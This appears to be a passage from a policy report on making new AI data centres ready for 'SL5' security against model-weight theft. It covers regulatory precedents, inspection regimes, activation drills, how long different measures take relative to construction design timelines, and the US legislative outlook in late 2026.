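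In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA also required companies to secure their networks against unlawful access, but it withdrew the ruling that November by two votes to one. The FCC (2025) said it had misread the law, and its chairman, Brendan Carr, argued that Congress had meant to guarantee wiretaps, not to regulate the security of whole networks. A readiness law could avoid this argument by stating who has to protect the new capability.

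Most SL5 features carry less of this risk. Unlike a wiretap system, which is built to give outsiders access, a radio shield keeps them out and has nothing for a hacker to log in to. The danger lies in the supporting information and systems, such as the drawings, the list of vetted staff, the code-signing keys and any system for ordering activation. If officials could cut a site's connections remotely, a foreign state might learn to do it too. It would be safer to deliver the order to people at the site and have them carry it out by hand.

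### Power stations with room for carbon capture

A power station with carbon capture removes carbon dioxide from its exhaust, compresses it and sends it away for storage underground. In 2009 the EU wanted new plants to be able to add carbon capture later, but did not want to require it while the technology was expensive and largely untried at full scale. Directive 2009/31/EC applies to new fuel-burning power stations of 300 megawatts or more. Their operators must assess whether storage sites are available, and whether transport and a later retrofit would be technically and economically feasible. If all these conditions are met, the operator must set aside space for the capture equipment.

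An operator doesn't have to reserve anything if it concludes that carbon capture will not pay. Britain applied the rule more strictly, through guidance issued in November 2009. Applicants had to show that they had enough space, a workable retrofit, a storage area under the seabed and a route to it. They also had to describe reasonable circumstances in which capture would become economic during the plant's life, which they could do by assuming a high enough carbon price.

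No operator appears to have converted a plant approved under the British rule to full-scale capture. The first large British gas plant with capture, on Teesside, is a new plant designed for it. Operators had neither a pipeline to connect to nor a good financial reason to convert, so the lack of conversions doesn't prove that reserving land was a mistake. Reserving land is also cheap, but it is only the easiest part of preparing for capture. An operator who wants to convert still has to buy the capture equipment and wait for somebody to build the pipeline.

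The House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee warned as early as 2008 that the prospect of carbon capture should not become a cover for building ordinary coal plants. At the time, the energy company E.ON was describing its planned coal plant at Kingsnorth in Kent as capture-ready, though it later dropped the project. A developer could misuse an "SL5-ready" label in the same way, by citing it to argue that it should be allowed to keep a dangerous model in a hall that was still connected to the internet.

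The 300-megawatt threshold was also a problem. Developers planned several gas plants at 299 megawatts, including Hirwaun in Wales and Progress Power in Suffolk, though the rule may not have been their only reason. If a readiness law for data centres started at 100 megawatts, some developers would probably plan theirs at 99. In February 2026, England replaced its version with a broader rule that has no 300-megawatt threshold and also lets plants prepare to burn hydrogen.

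Like these power stations, a data centre needs things from outside the site, including suitable chips and vetted staff. But its owner can do more in advance, because a shielded hall can serve ordinary customers from the day it opens, while capture equipment installed twenty years early would sit idle.

### How officials approve a secure room

The American government already has a way to check the construction of secure rooms. Under ICD 705, the source of the SL5 draft's construction rules, an accrediting official has to approve each room before an agency can use it. The official gets involved before construction and has to approve any major changes later. The table shows how the same steps could work for a data centre.

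| Stage | Secure government room | SL5-ready data hall |
|---|---|---|
| Before design | The official agrees that the room is needed and considers threats at the location | The inspector agrees which halls to prepare and against which threats |
| Before construction | The official approves the plans, and a TEMPEST specialist advises on radio leaks | The inspector approves the shielding, cable routes and openings for cooling |
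| During construction | A site security manager checks the work and controls who enters | Inspectors visit while the walls are open and photograph the joints |
| Before use | The builder submits a detailed checklist, and the official accredits the room | Engineers test each hall before anyone switches on the chips |
| During use | Officials inspect again from time to time | Inspectors repeat the test after any work on the walls |

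In the government's system, the site security manager oversees the work and a separate official accepts or rejects it. The SL5 draft leaves accreditation to the company, so a government that adopted it would need to restore this separation. It could also copy the rule that agencies should generally accept one another's accreditations, so that a landlord could show every tenant the same certificate.

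A shielded hall needs inspections during construction, so that the builder can repair faults cheaply, and a radio test at the end, so that the regulator knows whether the shield works. Inspectors cannot check everything while the walls are open. If 20 of a hall's 1,000 shielded joints are faulty, an inspector who checks 150 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one fault and can then order the builders to check the rest. If only one joint is faulty, the chance of finding it is just 15%, and a single gap may leak enough to matter. A radio test of the finished hall is more likely to detect that gap, but repairing it then may mean taking down a wall.

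To check chips, an inspector can match their serial numbers to purchase records and X-ray a few for signs of tampering. Chips that met the SL5 draft could also provide proof of their identity and of the firmware they run. Thiergart and colleagues want this proof to work even when an attacker controls the host processor, so an inspector could test a sample of chips without trusting the operator's software. No such test can rule out a back door designed into the chip, so the owner also needs to keep supplier records from the first order.

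### Who should do the inspecting

Government engineers, private auditors and customers would each be good at part of the checking. The ratings in the table are judgements, since nobody has yet inspected a data centre for SL5 readiness.

| Inspector | Skill | Independence | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Has long experience of secure rooms, but less of very large data halls | Takes no fee from the owner, but may want the site's computing power | Can use classified intelligence about threats |
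| Private auditor | Knows commercial networks and software, but may be unable to test shielding | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | Needs clearance for some of the government's standards |
| Customer | A developer knows its own software, while a bank knows little about shielding | Good when a tenant checks a landlord, absent when the developer owns the site | Depends on the lease |

Private auditing also lacks agreed methods. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked developing auditing protocols for AI companies seventh in importance. Irregular, the auditing company with a stake in that recommendation, may employ some of the best people to write the protocols, but a regulator should not let the same company write the test, sell advice on how to pass it and mark the result.

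The annual audits that Illinois requires from 2028 will start too late for auditors to see inside the walls of a hall finished in 2027. Yearly visits suit checks on staff vetting and software, but building inspections have to follow the construction schedule. If the developer had promised shielding, auditors could partly make up for the missed inspection by asking for photographs and test results from the construction.

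Using government inspectors would also create a security risk, because they would collect plans of the country's most valuable data centres and would have to protect those plans. *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network* (Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2026) reported that the FBI had found a suspected intrusion on the network it uses to manage wiretaps. It was not clear who was responsible. Inspectors could reduce the risk by leaving the detailed drawings at the site and taking away only the results.

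It is probably best to divide the work between government engineers, who would approve the design and test the shield, and a private auditor, chosen by the regulator and paid by the owner, who would check the vetting and the supplier records. A tenant should also have the right to repeat any test, because it will lose the most if the landlord has cheated. Under CALEA, the FBI eventually moved towards direct testing as well, and by 2008 it had an extensive programme for testing whether companies could carry out wiretaps on newer technologies.

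### The activation drill

A drill is the closest an inspector can get to seeing a site activate SL5. The inspector gives short notice, and the operator then clears part of a hall, disconnects it from outside networks, brings in vetted staff, loads a dummy model as large as a real one and runs only signed code. The inspector times each step and compares the results with the company's plan.

A full rehearsal would cost too much. Closing one 100-megawatt hall for a week could cost about $46 million in revenue, based on Phillips-Robins and colleagues' figure of nearly $200 million a month. A drill in a tenth of the hall would cost about $4.6 million, which is affordable once a year at a site that cost $44 billion. But a small drill can give a misleading result.

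Suppose a one-gigawatt site has ten halls, all of which have passed their shielding tests. The owner has a vetting programme, a signed plan for activation within 26 weeks, and 60 people already vetted for unescorted entry. The following numbers are invented, but the rules on escorts and pairs come from the SL5 draft.

After activation, each hall needs two of these people present at all times. Suppose it also needs three more to escort technicians. Keeping one post filled day and night takes about five people, so a hall needs about 25 and the site needs about 250. The owner is 190 short. When the order to activate arrives, the owner starts vetting ten people a week. Each check takes eight weeks, and seven in ten people pass.

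| Time since the order | Vetted staff | Halls the owner can run at SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 2 |
| 8 weeks | 60 | 2 |
| 26 weeks | 186 | 7 |
| 35 weeks | About 250 | 10 |

The site misses its deadline by nine weeks, even if everything else goes well. An auditor who read the plan would have found a working vetting programme, and a drill in one hall would have gone smoothly, because 60 people are more than enough for one hall. The auditor would have found the problem only by also asking how many people all ten halls needed and how quickly the company could vet them.

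The owner could meet the deadline by vetting another 64 people in advance and replacing those who leave. It might also be tempted to share vetted staff between several sites, sending them wherever the inspector was due next. An inspector could catch this by starting drills at two of the owner's sites on the same morning.

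## Which measures can act before the data centres are built?

Inspectors can test a data centre's shield only if someone required or chose it before the architects finished the drawings. The main practical advantage of informal pressure is that it can usually start sooner than a new law, although some formal measures are also quick. Whether a measure can act in time depends on how soon builders and chip makers finalise their designs and how long the measure takes to reach them.

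### When designs become hard to change

An American data centre takes about 24 months on average to go from project approval to running chips, so most sites that will open before December 2028 already have approval. Builders also have to order equipment early, so they make some choices before the design is complete. OxBlue's *The Four Forces Delaying Data Center Construction*, a blog post from a company that promotes cameras for building sites, puts the average wait for switchgear at 46 to 48 weeks and the wait for generators at up to 110 weeks. Building Design+Construction's *What really drives data center construction* advises developers to get written commitments from the power company before they approve the final design, and warns that one missed delivery can delay opening by six months.

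Late changes cause trouble even when technically possible. The consultancy PwC says data-centre projects can go wrong when specifications change after the early orders. Crowell & Moring suggest that contracts for equipment bought before the design is complete should cover the cost of redesign. A builder who is unsure about SL5 could use such a contract to fix the price of adding power conditioning later, and so have more time to decide.

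Changes to chips take longer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates one to three years to add a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers. It estimates two to five years for new chips with stronger security, including the time to replace most of the older ones. These estimates are for chips that could help verify a treaty, but such chips need many of the same protections as SL5 chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) favours additions to existing chips, because major design changes could take several years to reach production.

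Chip makers have a commercial reason to resist tightening the security features on an AI chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that doing so may delay the whole chip. A customer or government that wants better protection in 2029 therefore has to start negotiating now.

There appears to be no published count of how much announced capacity can no longer be changed cheaply. Some sites clearly can be, such as Paducah, where Brookfield is still looking for tenants and expects to finish in 2031. If construction keeps growing, later sites will also outnumber those already designed. For example, if 10 gigawatts open in 2027 and each year's openings are 50% larger than the last, about 25 gigawatts would open in 2027 and 2028, and about 56 in 2029 and 2030. A measure that missed every site opening before 2029 could still reach more than two-thirds of the four-year total,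 but it would do little to help meet the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029.

### How long the measures take

The table gives measured times where a comparable case exists. The times do not all start from the same point, so they allow only rough comparisons.

| Measure | Case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Electricity pledge, 2026 | 8 days from announcement to signing |
| Export rule | Rule on renting chips abroad, 2026 | 18 days after press reports about a major customer |
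| Emergency directive | First pipeline directive, 2021 | About 3 weeks after the Colonial attack |
| Voluntary technical draft | SL5 draft 0.1 | 12 months after the Task Force began |
| NIST standard | SP 800-171, third revision | 12 months from public draft to final text |
| NIST standard | SP 800-53, fifth revision | 37 months from public draft to final text |
| State law | California's SB 53 | About 12 months from introduction to taking effect |
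| Federal law and rules | Reliability rules for the power grid | 22 months from the law to the first enforceable rules |
| EU law | AI Act duties for general-purpose models | More than 4 years from proposal to application |

An agency that already has the legal power can act almost as quickly as companies can sign a pledge. In a case Lau and colleagues describe, the New York Times reported on 29 October 2026 that American officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Eighteen days later, on 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. A week after that, it added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist. The department may have started work on the rule before the scandal, so the rule may have taken longer than 18 days.

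Nvidia also moved quickly under pressure. Before its chief executive testified to Congress in early December, it announced new checks, including a requirement that some overseas cloud companies verify where their chips are. Verifying a chip's location is much easier than redesigning the chip.

A contract clause can bind a company on the day it signs, but the agency first needs written requirements and somebody to check compliance. Section 1513 has been in force for a year and sets no deadline for the Pentagon's security framework. CMMC took years to move from self-assessment towards outside certification. The timing of a lease depends on how quickly the parties agree. The Energy Department chose Savannah River for a data centre in July 2025 and was still negotiating the lease in 2026.

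A lease can let the government influence a data centre's security even after signing. Perkins Coie's *The Rack Report Newsletter* (2026) notes that the government may retain inspection rights on federal land, and that projects must often follow its security requirements throughout construction and operation. If the lease names a shielding standard, officials can enforce it before the walls are closed up.

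### A campus with its design fixed in mid-2027

Suppose a developer picks a site in December 2026, fixes the design at the end of June 2027 and opens the campus in July 2029. If the developer needs generators by March 2029 and they take 110 weeks to arrive, it has to order them by late January 2027, five months before the design is final. The power system is therefore the first part of the building that becomes expensive to change.

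The next table assumes that work on every measure starts in December 2026. It also assumes that NIST publishes a draft construction overlay in March 2027, that the Pentagon publishes its framework during 2027 and that Congress passes a law at the end of that year. These three dates are guesses, and the last is optimistic.

| Measure | Arrival | Could still change | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing or request from officials | January 2027 | Power equipment, walls, shielding, cable routes, vetting | Probably new chip designs |
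| Pledge or tenant's lease terms | March 2027 | Walls, shielding, cable routes, vetting | Some power equipment, probably new chip designs |
| Condition in a federal land lease | Spring 2027, if the site is on federal land | Walls, shielding, cable routes, vetting | Some power equipment, probably new chip designs |
| State law in force before the design is fixed | May 2027 | Walls, shielding, cable routes, vetting | Some power equipment, probably new chip designs |
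| State law in force after the design is fixed | January 2028 | Space for shielded racks, vetting, later supplier checks | Walls and room shielding, early equipment orders, probably new chip designs |
| Defence contract clause | Early 2028 | Space for shielded racks, vetting, later supplier checks | Walls and room shielding |
| Final NIST overlay | March 2028 to April 2030 | Vetting, later equipment | Walls and room shielding |
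| Federal law and rules | Mid-2028 to late 2029 | Vetting, software, replacement chips | Walls, room shielding, early equipment orders |

An export condition would matter only if the campus were abroad. The operator might not need an export licence until the chips were ready to ship, perhaps in early 2029, but announcing the condition before June 2027 would let the operator design the walls to meet it.

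Newly designed secure chips are unlikely to be in the campus when it opens, whichever measure is used. They are estimated to take two to five years, so a chip maker that started in January 2027 would finish between January 2029 and January 2032. A secure processor added to existing servers has a better chance, because it could arrive between January 2028 and January 2030. If neither is ready in time, the campus would have to wait until it next replaced its chips.

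Large campuses often open in stages, so slower measures can still affect the later halls. If the developer fixed the design of the last two of ten halls in mid-2028, a contract clause introduced that spring could still get them shielded. The developer could then keep its most sensitive models in those two halls, but could not carry out its largest training runs there.

A law can also influence builders before it passes. A bill introduced in January 2027 could apply to every hall whose owner finalises the design after July 2027, even if Congress passes the bill later. Congress has sometimes dated tax changes from the day it announced them, so that nobody could rush to beat the deadline. Builders will pay for shielding in advance only if they think the bill is likely to pass.

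### Washington in December 2026

The defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would be the quickest way to pass a federal requirement, but nobody appears to have proposed adding SL5 readiness to it. The House has passed its version, but a Senate vote to begin debate failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July, according to MeriTalk. Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle the bill and defence spending at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. House leaders of both parties want to add chip export restrictions, but those would not protect American data centres.

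A law that protects companies when they voluntarily share information about cyber threats expires on 11 December, the same day as a temporary extension of federal funding. The House version of the defence bill would extend the law until 2035. If it lapses, informal pressure on builders could weaken, because companies may be more reluctant to tell officials about attacks, and officials would then have less to put in the briefings that might persuade a builder.

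The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the next Congress, according to Lau and colleagues. They will need four Republican senators to end debate on most bills. If President Trump vetoes a bill, they will need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

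Crowell & Moring expect new bills on data centres and on the safety of frontier models but call the timing uncertain. In a sign of some cross-party agreement, the Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. Such a bill could make faster permits conditional on security, if somebody proposed the condition early in 2027.

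States can act faster than Congress, so efforts to override their laws affect how soon rules can be in place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Since then the administration has tried an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission. None of these is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

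The administration has had more success with informal pressure. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to a Utah senator that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on frontier AI, and the bill later died in the state Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says the letter helped stop it.

The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back in the next session. He opposes a federal proposal to override state laws for three years, and told a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). An override that began in mid-2027 would last until mid-2030, a year after the example campus opened. Utah's legislature meets early in the year and its laws usually take effect in May, so it could in theory act before the design was final. But Fiefia's bill covers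 safety plans and incident reports, not the physical design of data centres.

The EU's security duty for the most capable general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, though models on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The duty would therefore already apply to most developers fixing the design of a European campus in mid-2027. In Britain, the bill as introduced lets ministers set the start date of the data-centre duties through later regulations, so a British campus could have a final design before those duties apply.

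### Informal action now, law later

The usual compromise is to begin informally and legislate later. Nevo's plan, for example, would develop the tools for SL5 now and leave open whether governments later require their use, reward it or leave the choice to companies. IAPS wants a standard that starts with current best practice and develops in phases. Governments could then use it in procurement and export terms.

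The main objection to a voluntary programme is that it can make a law seem unnecessary. The importance of this objection depends on how long the programme delays the law. Suppose ten large campuses finalise their designs each year from 2027 to 2031. A pledge in early 2027 persuades the owners of three in ten to include shielding, and a law taking effect in January 2029 would cover all new designs.

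| Policy | Shielded designs, 2027–2028 | Shielded designs, 2029–2031 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge only | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Law only | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Pledge, then the law on time | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| Pledge, then the law a year late | 6 | 23 | 29 |

The pledge covers six campuses before the law starts, but each year that the law is delayed means it covers seven fewer. On these numbers, the pledge does more harm than good if it delays the law by more than about ten months. Someone who thinks SL5 will be needed in 2029 might still accept a longer delay, because only the early campuses would be ready in time.

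Recent events offer some evidence against the objection. Seven companies signed the electricity pledge in March 2026, yet eight months later the Senate advanced a bill on the same subject by a large majority. Lawmakers also kept pursuing stricter export controls after Nvidia introduced its new checks. But neither effort had become law by early December, and nobody knows whether either would have moved faster without the voluntary steps. Congress also faces less public pressure to keep working on radio shielding than on electricity costs.

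Waiting for a law can also weaken support for it, because owners who open unshielded halls in the meantime have a reason to oppose a strict rule or demand an exemption. A company that has already voluntarily spent $400 million on shielding may support a law that makes its rivals pay too, provided the law accepts the shielding it has already built.

Officials can reduce the risk by refusing to promise that a pledge will replace legislation. They can also ask signatories to report every six months how many new designs include the features. If only three of the first ten designs do, Congress will know by early 2028 that the pledge is not enough, while most designs for campuses opening in 2030 or later can still change.
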